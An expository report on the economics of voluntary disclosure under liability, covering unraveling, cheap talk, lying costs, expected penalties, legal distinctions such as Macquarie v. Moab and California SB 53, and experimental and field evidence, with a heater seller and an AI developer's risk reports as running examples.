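# The Economics of Voluntary Disclosure Under Liability: Silence, Selection and Vague Statements

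## Senders, receivers, evidence and liability

Voluntary disclosure is the release of private information by someone who could have withheld it. Economists have studied it mostly in markets, where sellers tend to know more about their goods than buyers do, and managers more about their company than investors do. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives two examples. A firm's officers show audited accounts and an earnings forecast to potential investors, and a furnace salesman shows a customer a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. A careful customer will wonder about the models missing from the chart. The formal theory goes back to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, which treated such encounters as games between an informed party, the sender, and an uninformed one, the receiver.

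Liability is exposure to a penalty for what one said or failed to say. It makes the sender worry about the penalty as well as the receiver's reaction, and a sensible receiver accounts for this when interpreting a statement or a silence.

This report uses two example senders throughout. One is a firm that sells a product, such as a heater. The other is a company that develops advanced AI models and reports on the risks of its own model to regulators, customers and the public. California regulates these risk reports through SB 53, a September 2025 law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the arrangement, in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies gain powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

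The sender's type is its private information, represented here by a number from 0 to 100. The number stands for the quality of the heater or the safety of the AI model, with 100 the best. Before hearing anything, the receiver considers every number equally likely (a uniform distribution), so its first estimate is the average, 50. A buyer pays a price equal to the quality it expects. For a regulator, the expected number can stand for how readily it lets a model onto the market. Real risks do not fit on a single scale, and the numbers are used only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

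### The order of play

The basic game runs in a fixed order. First, chance draws the sender's type. Second, the sender learns it, but the receiver does not. Third, the sender chooses a message or stays silent. Fourth, the receiver observes the message or the silence, revises its estimate of the type, and acts by buying, investing, approving or declining. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) sets out these four steps for the simplest case. Models with liability add a fifth step, in which the truth may come out and someone may penalize the sender. For example, the heater may fail in its first winter, or an outside tester may find that the AI model can do something its developer had ruled out. Much depends on how likely the truth is to come out.

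The sender chooses its message after seeing its type and cannot commit beforehand to publish whatever it finds. Jiang, in *Communication games between managers and market*, separates this case from models in which a manager fixes a disclosure rule before any results arrive. The receiver cannot commit either. An investor might like to promise a generous price to any firm that admits bad news, but once the news is out, the investor has no reason to pay more than the firm is worth. Jiang also presumes, as the whole literature does, that the two sides want different things, since otherwise the manager would always tell the whole truth. The difference is stark in the heater market, where every seller, good or bad, wants the buyer to think the quality is high.

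The receiver revises its estimate by Bayes' rule, which weights each possible type by how likely that type was to produce what the receiver observed. Suppose buyers know from experience that sellers with heaters above 50 always hand out a brochure, while sellers at 50 or below do so half the time. Of every 100 sellers, all 50 in the upper half hand one out, as do 25 of the 50 in the lower half. A buyer with a brochure therefore faces an upper-half seller with probability 50/75, or two thirds. Upper-half heaters average 75 and lower-half heaters 25, so the buyer's estimate rises from 50 to about 58. A buyer who gets no brochure knows that the seller is in the lower half, so the estimate falls from 50 to 25, a much larger change.

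Bayes' rule takes the sellers' habits as given. Equilibrium is the requirement that those habits make sense for the sellers too, so that beliefs fit behavior and behavior fits beliefs. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, state the usual version, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as four conditions:

1. Each type of sender sends whichever of its available messages brings the response it likes best.
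2. The receiver takes the action that is best for it, given what it believes after the message.
3. Those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from what senders of each type actually do.
4. Beliefs respect evidence. In the wording of *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), the receiver "deems impossible" any type that could not have sent the message.

Sobel's list covers games without evidence and has only the first three. The fourth matters when the receiver sees a message that no type is supposed to send. Bayes' rule then doesn't determine the receiver's belief, which might be almost anything. But if the message is a certificate that only heaters above 80 can obtain, the receiver must still conclude that the heater is above 80.

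Suppose sellers can announce any number from 0 to 100 at no cost, and buyers believe the number they hear. A seller with a heater of quality 20 will then announce 100, and so will every other seller. The buyers' trust no longer fits the sellers' behavior, so honest announcements with trusting buyers are not an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, buyers ignore the announcement and pay 50, and no seller has a reason to prefer one number to another. Economists call this babbling, and Sobel notes that such an equilibrium always exists when talk is free. When all types want the same response from the receiver, as all sellers here want a high price, they all induce the same response. Sobel concludes that this rules out meaningful free talk about quality.

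All of this assumes that the receiver understands the sender's incentives well. Many real buyers do not, and Ali and colleagues list naive receivers among the known reasons why there is less disclosure in practice than the classical models predict.

### Messages that prove something and messages that do not

The babbling result depends on the announcement being free and impossible to check. If either condition changes, the same seller with the same heater may be able to convey a great deal.

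A verifiable message is one that a sender can send only if it is true, such as an official driving record shown to an insurer. It need not be the whole truth. In Ali and colleagues' formal version, a message is a set of types, and a sender may present any set that contains its own type. The seller of a heater of quality 70 can prove that the quality is exactly 70, that it is at least 50, or only that it is between 0 and 100, which amounts to silence. The seller cannot prove that the quality is at least 80. Messages that many types could send, such as "at least 50", are called coarse. In the classical models, senders gain nothing from being free to withhold information, because receivers read silence as bad news and one type after another prefers to speak. Economists call this process unraveling.

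*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) mentions several possible reasons why a sender might be unable to say something false: the receiver or a third party can check the claim, the sender has a reputation to protect, or disclosure regulation dictates what it can say. Only the first makes a false statement futile. The other two expose the sender to a penalty, and the models treat a very large penalty as if it made false statements impossible.

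Cheap talk, like the free announcement in the babbling example, is the opposite extreme. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) define it as messages that do not directly affect anyone's payoff; they matter only if the listener acts on them. A shop assistant who tells a customer that a coat suits them is engaging in cheap talk, since nobody can check the remark and nobody will fine the assistant for it. Cheap talk may still carry information if the speaker and listener have some interests in common, as they do when the assistant wants the customer to come back.

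Between the extremes are messages that can be false at a cost. A taxpayer can report any income, for example, but a random audit may expose the lie and bring a penalty. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) lists such penalties as one of three sources of lying costs. The others are the work of falsifying records, as when a manager spends time manipulating the accounts, and a dislike of lying, for which there is experimental evidence. In Kartik's model, a sender of type *t* who claims to be type *m* bears a cost of *k* × *C*(*m*, *t*), where *C* rises at an increasing rate with the size of the lie and *k* scales the cost.

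Suppose *C* is the square of the exaggeration, *k* is 0.05 and buyers believe every claim. A seller of quality 60 who claims 70 then gains 10 in price and incurs 5 in lying costs, while one who claims 80 gains 20 and incurs 20. The most profitable exaggeration is 10 points. Buyers who understand this will mark every claim down. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, nearly every type overstates its quality, but the receiver is not systematically fooled. A sender who told the truth would be underrated, because the receiver would mark down an honest claim as well. Near the top of the scale there is no room to exaggerate further, so the best types bunch on the highest claims and the receiver cannot tell them apart.

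*Strategic Accounting Disclosure* (Stocken 2012), a survey of research on how firms report to investors, places the three kinds of message on a continuum, with verifiable disclosure at one end, cheap talk at the other and costly misreporting between them. Kartik's *k* covers much the same range. When *k* is zero, the message is cheap talk, and as *k* grows without limit, the sender comes close to telling the truth. A legal penalty for false statements helps determine *k*. Whether a developer's statement "our model cannot do this" counts as evidence or cheap talk therefore depends partly on enforcement, and the same statement may be more informative in one jurisdiction than in another.

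### Liability as a schedule of expected penalties

What matters to a sender who is deciding what to say is the penalty it can expect on average. That is a product of three terms:

expected penalty = probability of detection × probability of a finding against the sender × sanction

Detection means that someone notices the problem and pursues it. A finding means that a court or an authority then decides against the sender, which depends partly on how strong the evidence has to be. The sanction is the fine, damages or other consequence that follows. The product of these three terms differs for each combination of what the sender knew and what it said, and the full set of these values is the liability schedule.

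Suppose a seller of quality 40 could claim 70 and be believed, gaining 30 from the lie. If the chance of detection is 0.4, the chance of a finding is 0.75 and the sanction is 50, the expected penalty is only 15, so the seller still gains from lying. Doubling the sanction to 100 raises the expected penalty to 30, which seems just enough to remove the incentive to lie.

It is not enough if courts also penalize honest sellers by mistake. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, uses two error rates for parties who come to the authority's notice: the chance that a guilty party goes free and the chance that an innocent one is held liable. Deterrence depends on the gap between the expected penalties for violating and for complying. This gap equals the probability of detection, times the sanction, times one minus the sum of the two error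 rates. In the example the first error rate is 0.25; suppose the second is 0.10. The liar then faces an expected penalty of 30 and the honest seller faces 4, so honesty reduces the expected penalty by only 26. Lying is profitable again, and the sanction would have to exceed about 115 to prevent it.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistaken findings also discourage people from taking part in a useful activity at all. When the activity is making statements, not taking part means saying nothing.

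The three terms can substitute for one another, up to a point. If the authority catches one violation in four and never errs after that, a fine of four times the harm makes the expected fine equal to the harm. A risk-neutral sender would respond the same way to a likely small fine and an unlikely large one if the expected fine is the same. But few people are risk-neutral on that scale, and the authority cannot collect more than the sender owns.

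### What the sender is liable for

A schedule also has to specify which conduct triggers the penalty. Lawyers distinguish misstatements, half-truths and omissions. A misstatement is a false statement, such as a seller's claim that a heater passed a fire test it failed. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, as when the seller reports that the heater passed but not that it ran at half power during the test. An omission is silence about a fact whose absence doesn't make any statement misleading. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) depended on the difference between half-truths and omissions. Justice Sotomayor's opinion, as SCOTUSblog reported it, illustrated that difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. It is an omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and a half-truth if he tells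 them only that he had dessert.

A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil containing about 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5 percent cap on sulfur in ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell 41 percent, and an investor sued under the main US rule against securities fraud. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that this rule covers lies and half-truths but not pure omissions, even when another regulation requires the company to disclose the information. Private investors therefore cannot use the rule against silence alone, though the securities regulator can still enforce the duty to disclose. A different statute does create liability for omitting a required fact from the registration documents a company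 files before it sells securities. The expected penalty for hiding the same fact can thus differ depending on whether the company misleads investors with a lie or half-truth, stays silent, or omits the fact from a registration document.

The last distinction is whether liability depends on the sender's state of mind and care. In Polinsky and Shavell's terms, an injurer under strict liability pays whenever harm occurs, while one under fault-based liability pays only if its behavior fell short of a standard. Applied to statements, a strict rule penalizes a seller whose claim turns out false, even if the seller tested the heater thoroughly and believed the claim. A fault-based rule penalizes only a seller who knew the claim was false or failed to check it. A careful sender then need not fear an unlucky result, but the court must also decide what proper care would have been and whether the sender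 took it. If courts get this wrong, senders have a motive to take excessive precautions to avoid looking careless.

*California SB 53* (2025) combines several of these elements. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, which covers half-truths as well as lies. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless developer gets no protection. An analysis for the California Assembly lists that exemption among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. The enacted law sets the maximum at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release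 a new model. Failing to publish carries the same maximum penalty, and the good-faith exemption does not apply because it covers only statements.

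## Why silence should reveal everything: the unraveling argument

In the classical model, a seller knows the quality of a heater and can prove it to buyers at no cost. In equilibrium, every seller except the very worst reveals the quality, and buyers conclude that the quality is zero if the seller stays silent. Kip Viscusi published a version of the argument in 1978, and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published another in 1980, before the separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

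The result appeals to policymakers because it implies that they can get the benefits of mandatory disclosure without a mandate, which industry groups often oppose. If claims are verifiable and cheap to make, competition for buyers should lead sellers to disclose voluntarily. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, credit this reasoning with inspiring certification agencies, standardized information displays and truth-in-advertising laws.

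### From 50 down to zero

Suppose that no seller discloses anything, so buyers pay 50, the average quality. A seller of quality 80 loses 30 by staying silent and would rather prove the quality, as would every other seller above 50. That leaves only sellers between 0 and 50 silent, and buyers who realize this pay 25. Now the sellers between 25 and 50 do better to disclose, and the price buyers pay silent sellers falls to 12.5, then to 6.25. The price halves each round and is below 0.4 after seven. The process cannot stop above zero because the best of the remaining silent sellers are always worth more than the average, which is all that buyers will pay.

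The rounds only illustrate the logic. In the actual game, each seller moves once. If buyers pay a silent seller a price *p*, sellers with quality above *p* disclose because they get more by doing so, and sellers below *p* stay silent because they would get less. The silent sellers' quality therefore ranges from 0 to *p* and averages *p*/2. In equilibrium, buyers pay exactly that average, so *p* = *p*/2, and *p* must be zero. The factor of one half comes from the uniform distribution, but the price of silence is zero however quality is distributed between 0 and 100, because sellers with quality below a positive *p* are worth less than *p* on average.

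Coarse messages such as "at least 50" unravel too. If all the sellers between 50 and 100 used that message, buyers would pay 75, and the sellers above 75 would prefer to prove their exact quality. The same reasoning then applies to the sellers who remain, until buyers read "at least 50" as "exactly 50". Ali and colleagues state the general principle that any group of types sending the same message contains some type that strictly prefers to separate from the others. *Module 13*, a set of lecture notes by Georgiadis, allows only "at least" messages and has two buyers bid against each other, which makes the price equal expected quality.

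Buyers who assume the worst that a message allows are called skeptical. Their skepticism follows from Bayes' rule once every seller better than that worst case has a reason to say more.

The proof also assumes that buyers respond sensibly to messages they did not expect. Jin and colleagues describe how, without this assumption, there can be an outcome in which no seller reports, buyers pay the average, and sellers keep quiet because buyers would treat anyone who reported as the worst type. Each side is responding well to the other as long as nobody reports. The equilibrium conditions set out earlier rule this out by requiring buyers to believe proof and act on it.

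### What the argument assumes

The proof used six premises, and unraveling can fail if any one of them does.

1. **The receiver knows that the sender is informed.** If the seller may never have tested the heater, silence could be innocent and buyers cannot assume the worst. Farrell (1985), in *Voluntary disclosure*, examined how robust unraveling is, and later researchers cite his work for this case, together with a paper by Ronald Dye from the same year.
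2. **Disclosure is free.** If proof costs money, sellers who would gain less than the cost stay silent.
3. **Messages are verifiable.** If nobody can check them, the outcome is the babbling equilibrium, with a price of 50.
4. **Every type gains by looking better.** A seller has no reason to prove high quality if the proof doesn't raise its profit.
5. **The receiver is skeptical.** If buyers pay a good price after silence, sellers with poor heaters will take it.
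6. **The sender knows what the receiver wants.** Otherwise the sender cannot tell which news is good news.

The fourth premise can fail even in an ordinary market with costless proof. Hotz and Xiao's *Strategic Information Disclosure* studies firms whose products differ in several attributes and whose customers have different tastes. Customers may become more responsive to price when they are better informed, so even a high-quality firm can prefer to reveal nothing.

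The classical game is also played only once. A firm that reports good figures this year may find it harder to explain silence next year if its figures are bad. Jin and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Grubb in which this worry keeps a sender from disclosing even favorable news.

### When the receiver sets the terms

In the heater market, competition between buyers ensures that a seller who proves higher quality gets a higher price. The result changes if the receiver can take the whole gain. In Ali and colleagues' main example, the sender is instead a buyer who knows what a heater is worth to her, and the receiver is a monopolist who sets a take-it-or-leave-it price.

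Suppose a buyer's valuation of a heater is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the monopolist can make heaters at no cost. If it learns nothing about her, it charges 50. Half of all buyers accept, so it earns 25 per buyer on average. A buyer who values the heater at 80 gains 30. If she proves her valuation, the monopolist charges 80 and she gains nothing. A buyer with a valuation of 40 would not buy at 50, but she gains nothing from proving her valuation either, since the monopolist would charge her 40. No buyer strictly prefers to reveal her exact valuation, so the step that breaks up every group in the classical proof fails.

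Buyers can still gain from evidence if it proves only a range for their valuation. Suppose those with valuations above 50 stay silent, those between 25 and 50 prove that they are in that range, those between 12.5 and 25 do the same for theirs, and so on. The monopolist does best to charge the lowest valuation in each range, so silent buyers pay 50, the next group pays 25 and the one after that 12.5. Every buyer now buys, and the average buyer surplus is about 16.7, compared with 12.5 when nobody could disclose. The monopolist earns about 33.3 on average instead of 25. A buyer gains nothing by sending any other message, provided the monopolist responds by charging the highest valuation that the message allows.

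There is also an equilibrium in which the monopolist assumes that any silent buyer has a valuation of 100. Every buyer then proves her exact valuation and pays that amount, so she gains no surplus. The option to disclose can therefore make buyers better or worse off.

Ali and colleagues prove that the range of outcomes is as wide as it could be. Whatever average payoffs the two sides would get if the sender could commit in advance to a rule for releasing information, some equilibrium of the disclosure game comes arbitrarily close to them. The theorem requires that the sender never strictly gains from revealing everything, that every message has a "worst-case" type whom no sender of that message would want to be taken for, and that types are continuous, with some smoothness in the receiver's payoff.

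The first of these conditions also holds in some political bargaining. Suppose a proposer wants the highest possible budget, while a second party wants a budget of 30 and can veto the proposal, which would leave the budget at zero. If the second party dislikes being 30 above its ideal as much as being 30 below it, it will accept anything up to 60. A proposer who knows the second party's ideal will ask for exactly 60, so the second party gains nothing by revealing it.

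The theorem bears on whether insurers should be allowed to use genetic information that customers volunteer. A 2008 US law forbids health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that customers would otherwise, in effect, have to disclose them. Ali and colleagues find that allowing disclosure could leave customers nearly as well off as they could be under any disclosure rule, or worse off than under a ban. The outcome depends on which equilibrium insurers and customers settle into, and the theory doesn't determine that.

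Glode and two co-authors (2018) study a related case, a trade in which the uninformed side has market power, and find that the informed side does best by disclosing only part of what it knows.

### When the sender does not know what the audience wants

A politician deciding whether to publish old tax returns may not know if voters want to see a high income, which suggests success, or a low one, which excuses a small tax bill. Philip Bond and Yao Zeng use this example in *Silence is Safest* (2018), a summary of their model on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They show that such doubt can prevent unraveling, but only if the sender also dislikes risk. A sender who cared only about the average outcome could still rank its types by how much they would gain from disclosing, and the usual argument would hold.

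Their main example is a company selling securities, with cash flow volatility measured from 0 for the steadiest company to 100 for the most volatile. Half of all investors like volatility and pay the company's number. The other half dislike it and pay 100 minus the number. The company doesn't know which kind it will face. If it discloses 90, it will get either 90 or 10. If it discloses 55, it will get either 55 or 45. The average is 50 in both cases, but the first gamble is much riskier.

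Suppose the company values money at its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk, so an even chance of 90 or 10 is worth as much to it as a certain 40. Suppose also that investors dislike uncertainty and pay 10 less when a company is silent. In equilibrium, companies below 10 and above 90 stay silent and the rest disclose. Investors infer that a silent company is at one extreme or the other but can't tell which, so both kinds of investor estimate 50, subtract 10 and pay 40. A company at 100 stays silent because disclosing would give it an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worth only 25 to it. A company at 70 discloses because its even chance of 70 or 30 is worth about 48.

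The example also shows why both conditions are necessary. A company indifferent to risk would value any disclosure at 50 and silence at 40, so it would always disclose. Investors' dislike of uncertainty, by contrast, encourages disclosure. If they subtracted 20 for silence instead of 10, only companies within about one point of either end would stay silent. Bond and Zeng show more generally that more risk-averse senders disclose less and more risk-averse receivers induce more disclosure.

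In this model, silence is bad news only in that it is imprecise. Investors do not conclude that a silent company is of low quality, because they disagree about what low quality would be. The same logic may apply to another of Bond and Zeng's examples, a company that doesn't know whether investors or a regulator will pay more attention to its announcement.

### Receivers who do not draw the inference

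The remaining premise is that buyers read silence correctly. Suppose a share *n* of buyers are naive and pay 50 after silence as if they had learned nothing, while the others work out the true average quality of silent sellers. If sellers below some threshold *x* stay silent, the sophisticated buyers pay *x*/2. The seller at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so

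*x* = 50*n* + (1 − *n*)*x*/2, which gives *x* = 100*n*/(1 + *n*).

If one buyer in five is naive, sellers below about 17 stay silent. The threshold rises to 33 if half the buyers are naive and to 50 if all of them are, so half the sellers still disclose even when no buyer is skeptical. Naive buyers also raise the amount a sophisticated buyer should pay for a silent seller's heater, from zero to about 17 when the threshold is 33.

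Jin and colleagues tested how people respond to silence by having 212 students at New York University each play 45 rounds of a game. In each round, a computer paired the students anonymously, made one member of each pair the sender, and showed the sender a secret whole number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The sender could either report the number or say nothing, and could not lie or be vague. The receiver then guessed the number in steps of one half. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher it was. After a round, nobody learned what an unreported number had been. In theory, senders will report every number except 1, and receivers will guess 1 whenever they see no report.

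In a separate experiment, 34 participants played the same game but learned the true number, the guess and the payoffs after every round. The table compares their last ten rounds with all but the first five rounds of the main experiment.

| | No feedback | Feedback after every round |
|---|---|---|
| Senders reporting a 1 | 5.7% | 28% |
| Senders reporting a 2 | 40.8% | 85.2% |
| Senders reporting a 3 | 88.6% | 100% |
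| Senders reporting a 4 or 5 | over 97.7% | 100% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.02 | 1.23 |

Unraveling began in the main experiment but stalled at 2. Senders with a 2 did about equally well whether they disclosed it or not, because silence brought an average guess of 2.02. Receivers guessed too high on average, as the numbers that senders withheld averaged only 1.58. A guess of 2 reduced a receiver's expected earnings by less than 3 percent compared with the best guess, 1.5. But 18 percent of guesses after silence were 3, the average of all five numbers, and a guess of 3 reduced expected earnings by about a quarter. The pattern was much the same in a second sample of 120 people at Harvard Business School, many of whom were not students.

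Most participants understood that senders hide low numbers. When the researchers asked the Harvard group how often senders had reported each number, the median answers were 3.5 percent for a 1, 20 percent for a 2, 50 percent for a 3 and almost 100 percent for the highest two. But participants failed to use this knowledge when they guessed. Their usual guesses after silence were about 0.35 higher than their own beliefs about senders implied. In another task, 38 participants guessed numbers that they themselves had withheld in earlier rounds, and their guesses were still 0.34 too high on average.

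Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin modeled this kind of error in 2005 under the name "cursed equilibrium". A cursed receiver's estimate is a weighted average of the correct inference and the estimate it would make if the sender's silence meant nothing. The average guess of 2.02 corresponds to a weight of about 0.31 on the latter estimate. A single buyer with that weight pays the same when the seller is silent as a mixed population in which 31 percent are naive, so the formula above applies and gives a threshold of about 24. The senders in the experiment were in fact divided at the number 2, which corresponds to 25 on a scale from 0 to 100.

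Jin and colleagues also tested whether risk aversion or kindness toward senders explained the high guesses. More risk-averse receivers did not guess noticeably higher. Kindness did not explain the high guesses either, because guesses rose rather than fell when 26 participants guessed again in a task where the sender's pay no longer depended on the answer. Four of them moved from 1 to 3. Some of the apparent skepticism in the main game may therefore have been a way of punishing senders for keeping quiet.

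Feedback after every round brought behavior close to the theory, and earlier laboratory studies that gave such feedback had also found unraveling. Buyers outside the laboratory seldom get it. Someone who eats an unlabeled salad dressing doesn't find out how much fat it contained. The researchers therefore showed 34 participants something closer to what a consumer magazine could publish, a count of how often senders had reported and withheld each number. In the next five rounds, senders with a 2 reported it 74 percent of the time, up from 45.5 percent. Publishing only the average of the reported numbers did not improve guesses, because that average contains no information about the withheld numbers. The test of the full counts was small and short, and the journal version, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), emphasizes repeated feedback instead. It describes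 many receivers as insufficiently skeptical without that feedback, and finds that senders predicted the receivers' responses accurately on average.

### Job applicants, restaurants and business schools

Lane and Zhou (2021), in *Failure of Unravelling Theory?*, tested the argument in the British job market. Universities there award degrees in classes, and applicants may leave the class off their CV. The researchers sent 12,301 applications from invented graduates and varied what the CVs revealed. Applicants who left out their class received positive responses significantly more often than those who disclosed the lowest class, and about as often as those who disclosed one in the middle of the scale.

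This is strong evidence against the prediction that silence gets the worst possible reading, but it doesn't show that the employers were naive. Lane and Zhou's later journal version, *Voluntary quality disclosure in the Labour market*, reports data from Monster.co.uk suggesting that about a third of recent graduates withhold their degree class. If many of them have respectable degrees, a middling estimate may be correct. The laboratory test can separate the two explanations because the experimenters knew every number the senders withheld.

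Since 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, have been able to choose whether to display a hygiene grade from A to D. Bederson, Jin and colleagues report in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58 percent of inspections led to an online posting. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often, as one would expect if some diners do not take silence as a sign of a poor grade. But among restaurants with an A, the cleaner ones disclosed less often than those that had only just earned the grade. Bederson and colleagues attribute this to countersignaling, in which a restaurant that diners already think well of stays silent to set itself apart from weaker ones that show their grade. Countersignaling requires receivers to have some other information about quality, which the classical model rules out.

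Business schools behave similarly. Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith found in 2015 that the top schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Bond and Zeng cite both the schools and the restaurants as support for their model, in which extreme types stay silent. The fit is loose, because the model depends on audiences that want opposite things, and it is hard to think of diners who would prefer a dirtier kitchen. Countersignaling seems the better explanation for restaurants, and probably for famous schools too, because applicants already know roughly where those schools stand.

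*Limits of Unraveling*, Brendel's preliminary review of laboratory and field studies, examines which premise of the argument fails in practice. She identifies buyers' limited rationality as one essential failure, and finds that buyers misjudge silence more as the market becomes more complex. Sellers mostly respond sensibly to the buyers they face, so withholding bad news from such buyers is usually not a mistake.

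## When the audience does not know whether the sender has evidence

The first premise of the unraveling argument, that buyers know the seller is informed, is often false. A buyer who hears nothing can't tell whether a heater was never tested or tested badly. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back news, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company earns. The best-known answer became that investors don't know whether the managers have any news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model that most later work uses.

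### Hiding among the untested

The seller has evidence of its exact quality with probability *p*, whatever that quality is. Proof is still free and reliable. Buyers know *p* but not whether the seller has evidence, and a seller without evidence cannot prove that it has none. Sellers with bad results can therefore pass for untested ones, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out.

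A seller with evidence again discloses only if its quality exceeds the price of silence, so the disclosure threshold *x* equals the expected quality of a silent seller. Untested sellers are a share 1 − *p* of all sellers and average 50. Sellers who withhold a result below *x* are a share *p* × *x*/100 and average *x*/2. The threshold therefore satisfies

*x* = [50(1 − *p*) + *px*²/200] / [(1 − *p*) + *px*/100].

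Multiplying out and collecting terms gives *px*² + 200(1 − *p*)*x* − 10,000(1 − *p*) = 0. If *s* stands for the square root of 1 − *p*, the positive solution is 100(*s* − *s*²)/(1 − *s*²), which simplifies to

*x* = 100*s*/(1 + *s*).

Suppose *p* is 0.75, so that *s* is 0.5 and the threshold is 33. Of every 100 sellers, 25 are untested and average 50. Another 25 have results below 33 and average about 17. Together, these 50 silent sellers average 33, which equals the threshold.

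| Chance that a seller has evidence | Threshold | Sellers who stay silent | Silent sellers who are withholding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

Buyers are right on average, so the average price across all sellers is still 50. What changes is who gets the money. With *p* at 0.75, untested sellers receive 33 when their heaters are worth 50 on average, and the sellers with bad results gain exactly what the untested ones lose. The same balance determines the threshold for any distribution of quality. If *μ* is the average quality and *F*(*t*) the share of heaters with quality below *t*, the condition that Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives becomes, in the notation used here,

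(1 − *p*)(*μ* − *x*) = *p* ∫₀ˣ *F*(*t*) d*t*.

The left side is the loss to untested sellers, and the right side is the gain to those who withhold. As *x* rises from zero to the average, *μ*, the loss falls to zero and the gain rises from zero. The two are equal at exactly one value of *x*, which is below *μ*, so there is only one equilibrium.

Buyers in this equilibrium also hold the lowest estimate of silent sellers' average value that any disclosure rule could justify. When *p* is 0.75, that estimate is 33. If sellers instead withheld everything below 50, or only results below 20, silent sellers would average 35 in either case. Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer established in 2011 that no disclosure rule can bring the average below its equilibrium level.

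### Why better-informed sellers disclose more

The threshold falls as *p* rises because buyers become less likely to believe that a silent seller has no evidence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) separates this effect from the change in the threshold. If sellers keep the same threshold, a higher *p* always makes a silent seller more likely to be concealing something. Suppose *p* rises from 0.75 to 0.96 while sellers still withhold everything below 33. Only 4 in 100 sellers are now untested, while 32 are withholding, so buyers pay a silent seller about 20. A seller of quality 25 now prefers to disclose. As such sellers disclose, the price buyers pay silent sellers falls further and more sellers disclose, until the threshold reaches 17.

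When *p* = 1, every seller is tested, *s* is zero and unraveling is complete. Jiang describes the difference as the benefit of the doubt, which silent managers get only if the market thinks they may be uninformed. Even a small share of untested sellers raises the threshold noticeably, because the formula depends on the square root of that share. When only 1 percent are untested, tested sellers with values below 9 still stay silent. For the threshold to fall to 1, no more than about one seller in 10,000 could be untested.

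The formula is the same as the one for naive buyers, with *s* in place of the naive share *n*. A silent seller is untested with probability *s*, so a rational buyer gives the prior average of 50 a weight of *s*. If sellers below 33 stay silent, half the buyers might be naive, or no buyers might be naive and a quarter of the sellers untested. Someone who sees only which sellers disclose can't tell which is true.

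Smith shows that if quality follows a normal distribution, neither its mean nor its variance affects how often firms disclose, because the disclosure threshold moves with them. If investors already know which firms are profitable, the model does not support the argument of some empirical researchers that more profitable firms disclose more.

### Which silences the model explains

The model fits drug trials well. A company with a patent has little to fear from competitors who read its results, and investors don't know when those results will arrive. The model fits poorly where the sender obviously has the information, as when a company blacks out parts of a contract it has signed. Smith thinks the cost of disclosure explains such cases better. Smith also doubts that the model fits earnings forecasts, a common application and one of Dye's own examples, because it is hard to see how a firm could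 know nothing useful about its own earnings.

When evidence can arrive at any time, a sender may also choose when to release it. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) finds that the sender releases dated bad evidence only after a delay, and may hold back undated good evidence so that it looks fresh later.

Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2018), in *A Model of Voluntary Managerial Disclosure*, treat a manager as uninformed when a study was inconclusive, which may be the most common kind of ignorance. They prove that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when investors don't know whether a manager is informed, even if managers aren't trying to maximize the share price. In the classical game every seller can disclose, so buyers are free to assume the worst about one who stays silent. Here uninformed managers must stay silent, so investors have to use Bayes' rule to interpret silence.

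The news a manager hides depends on what the manager wants. A manager who always wants a higher price hides bad news, as in Dye's model. A manager whose preferred price changes more with the firm's value than investors' preferred price does will reveal very good and very bad news and hide the news in between. Hummel and colleagues think the second pattern fits the data better, because firms are more likely to announce very bad news than moderately bad news. Smith notes that managers forecast bad news more often than the standard models can explain, and suggests reputation and the fear of lawsuits as possible reasons. So the threshold formula is probably a better guide to a seller making a single sale than to a manager who faces the same investors every quarter.

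### If the sender could prove its ignorance

If an untested seller could show that it had no results, it would, because buyers would pay it 50 instead of 33. Buyers would then know that any silent seller had evidence, and unraveling would start again.

It is hard for a sender to prove that it has no evidence. An AI developer can hand over the results of a test it ran, but it is hard to imagine a document showing that nobody in the company ever ran one. A registry that records every test before it begins would come close to proving this if nobody could test outside it.

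The threshold can fall sharply even when only some untested sellers can prove they are untested. Suppose that *p* is 0.75 and four in five untested sellers have such proof. Of every 100 sellers, 80 might then stay silent, and 75 of those have evidence. The threshold falls from 33 to 20. The 5 untested sellers who lack proof are worse off, because buyers now pay them 20 instead of 33.

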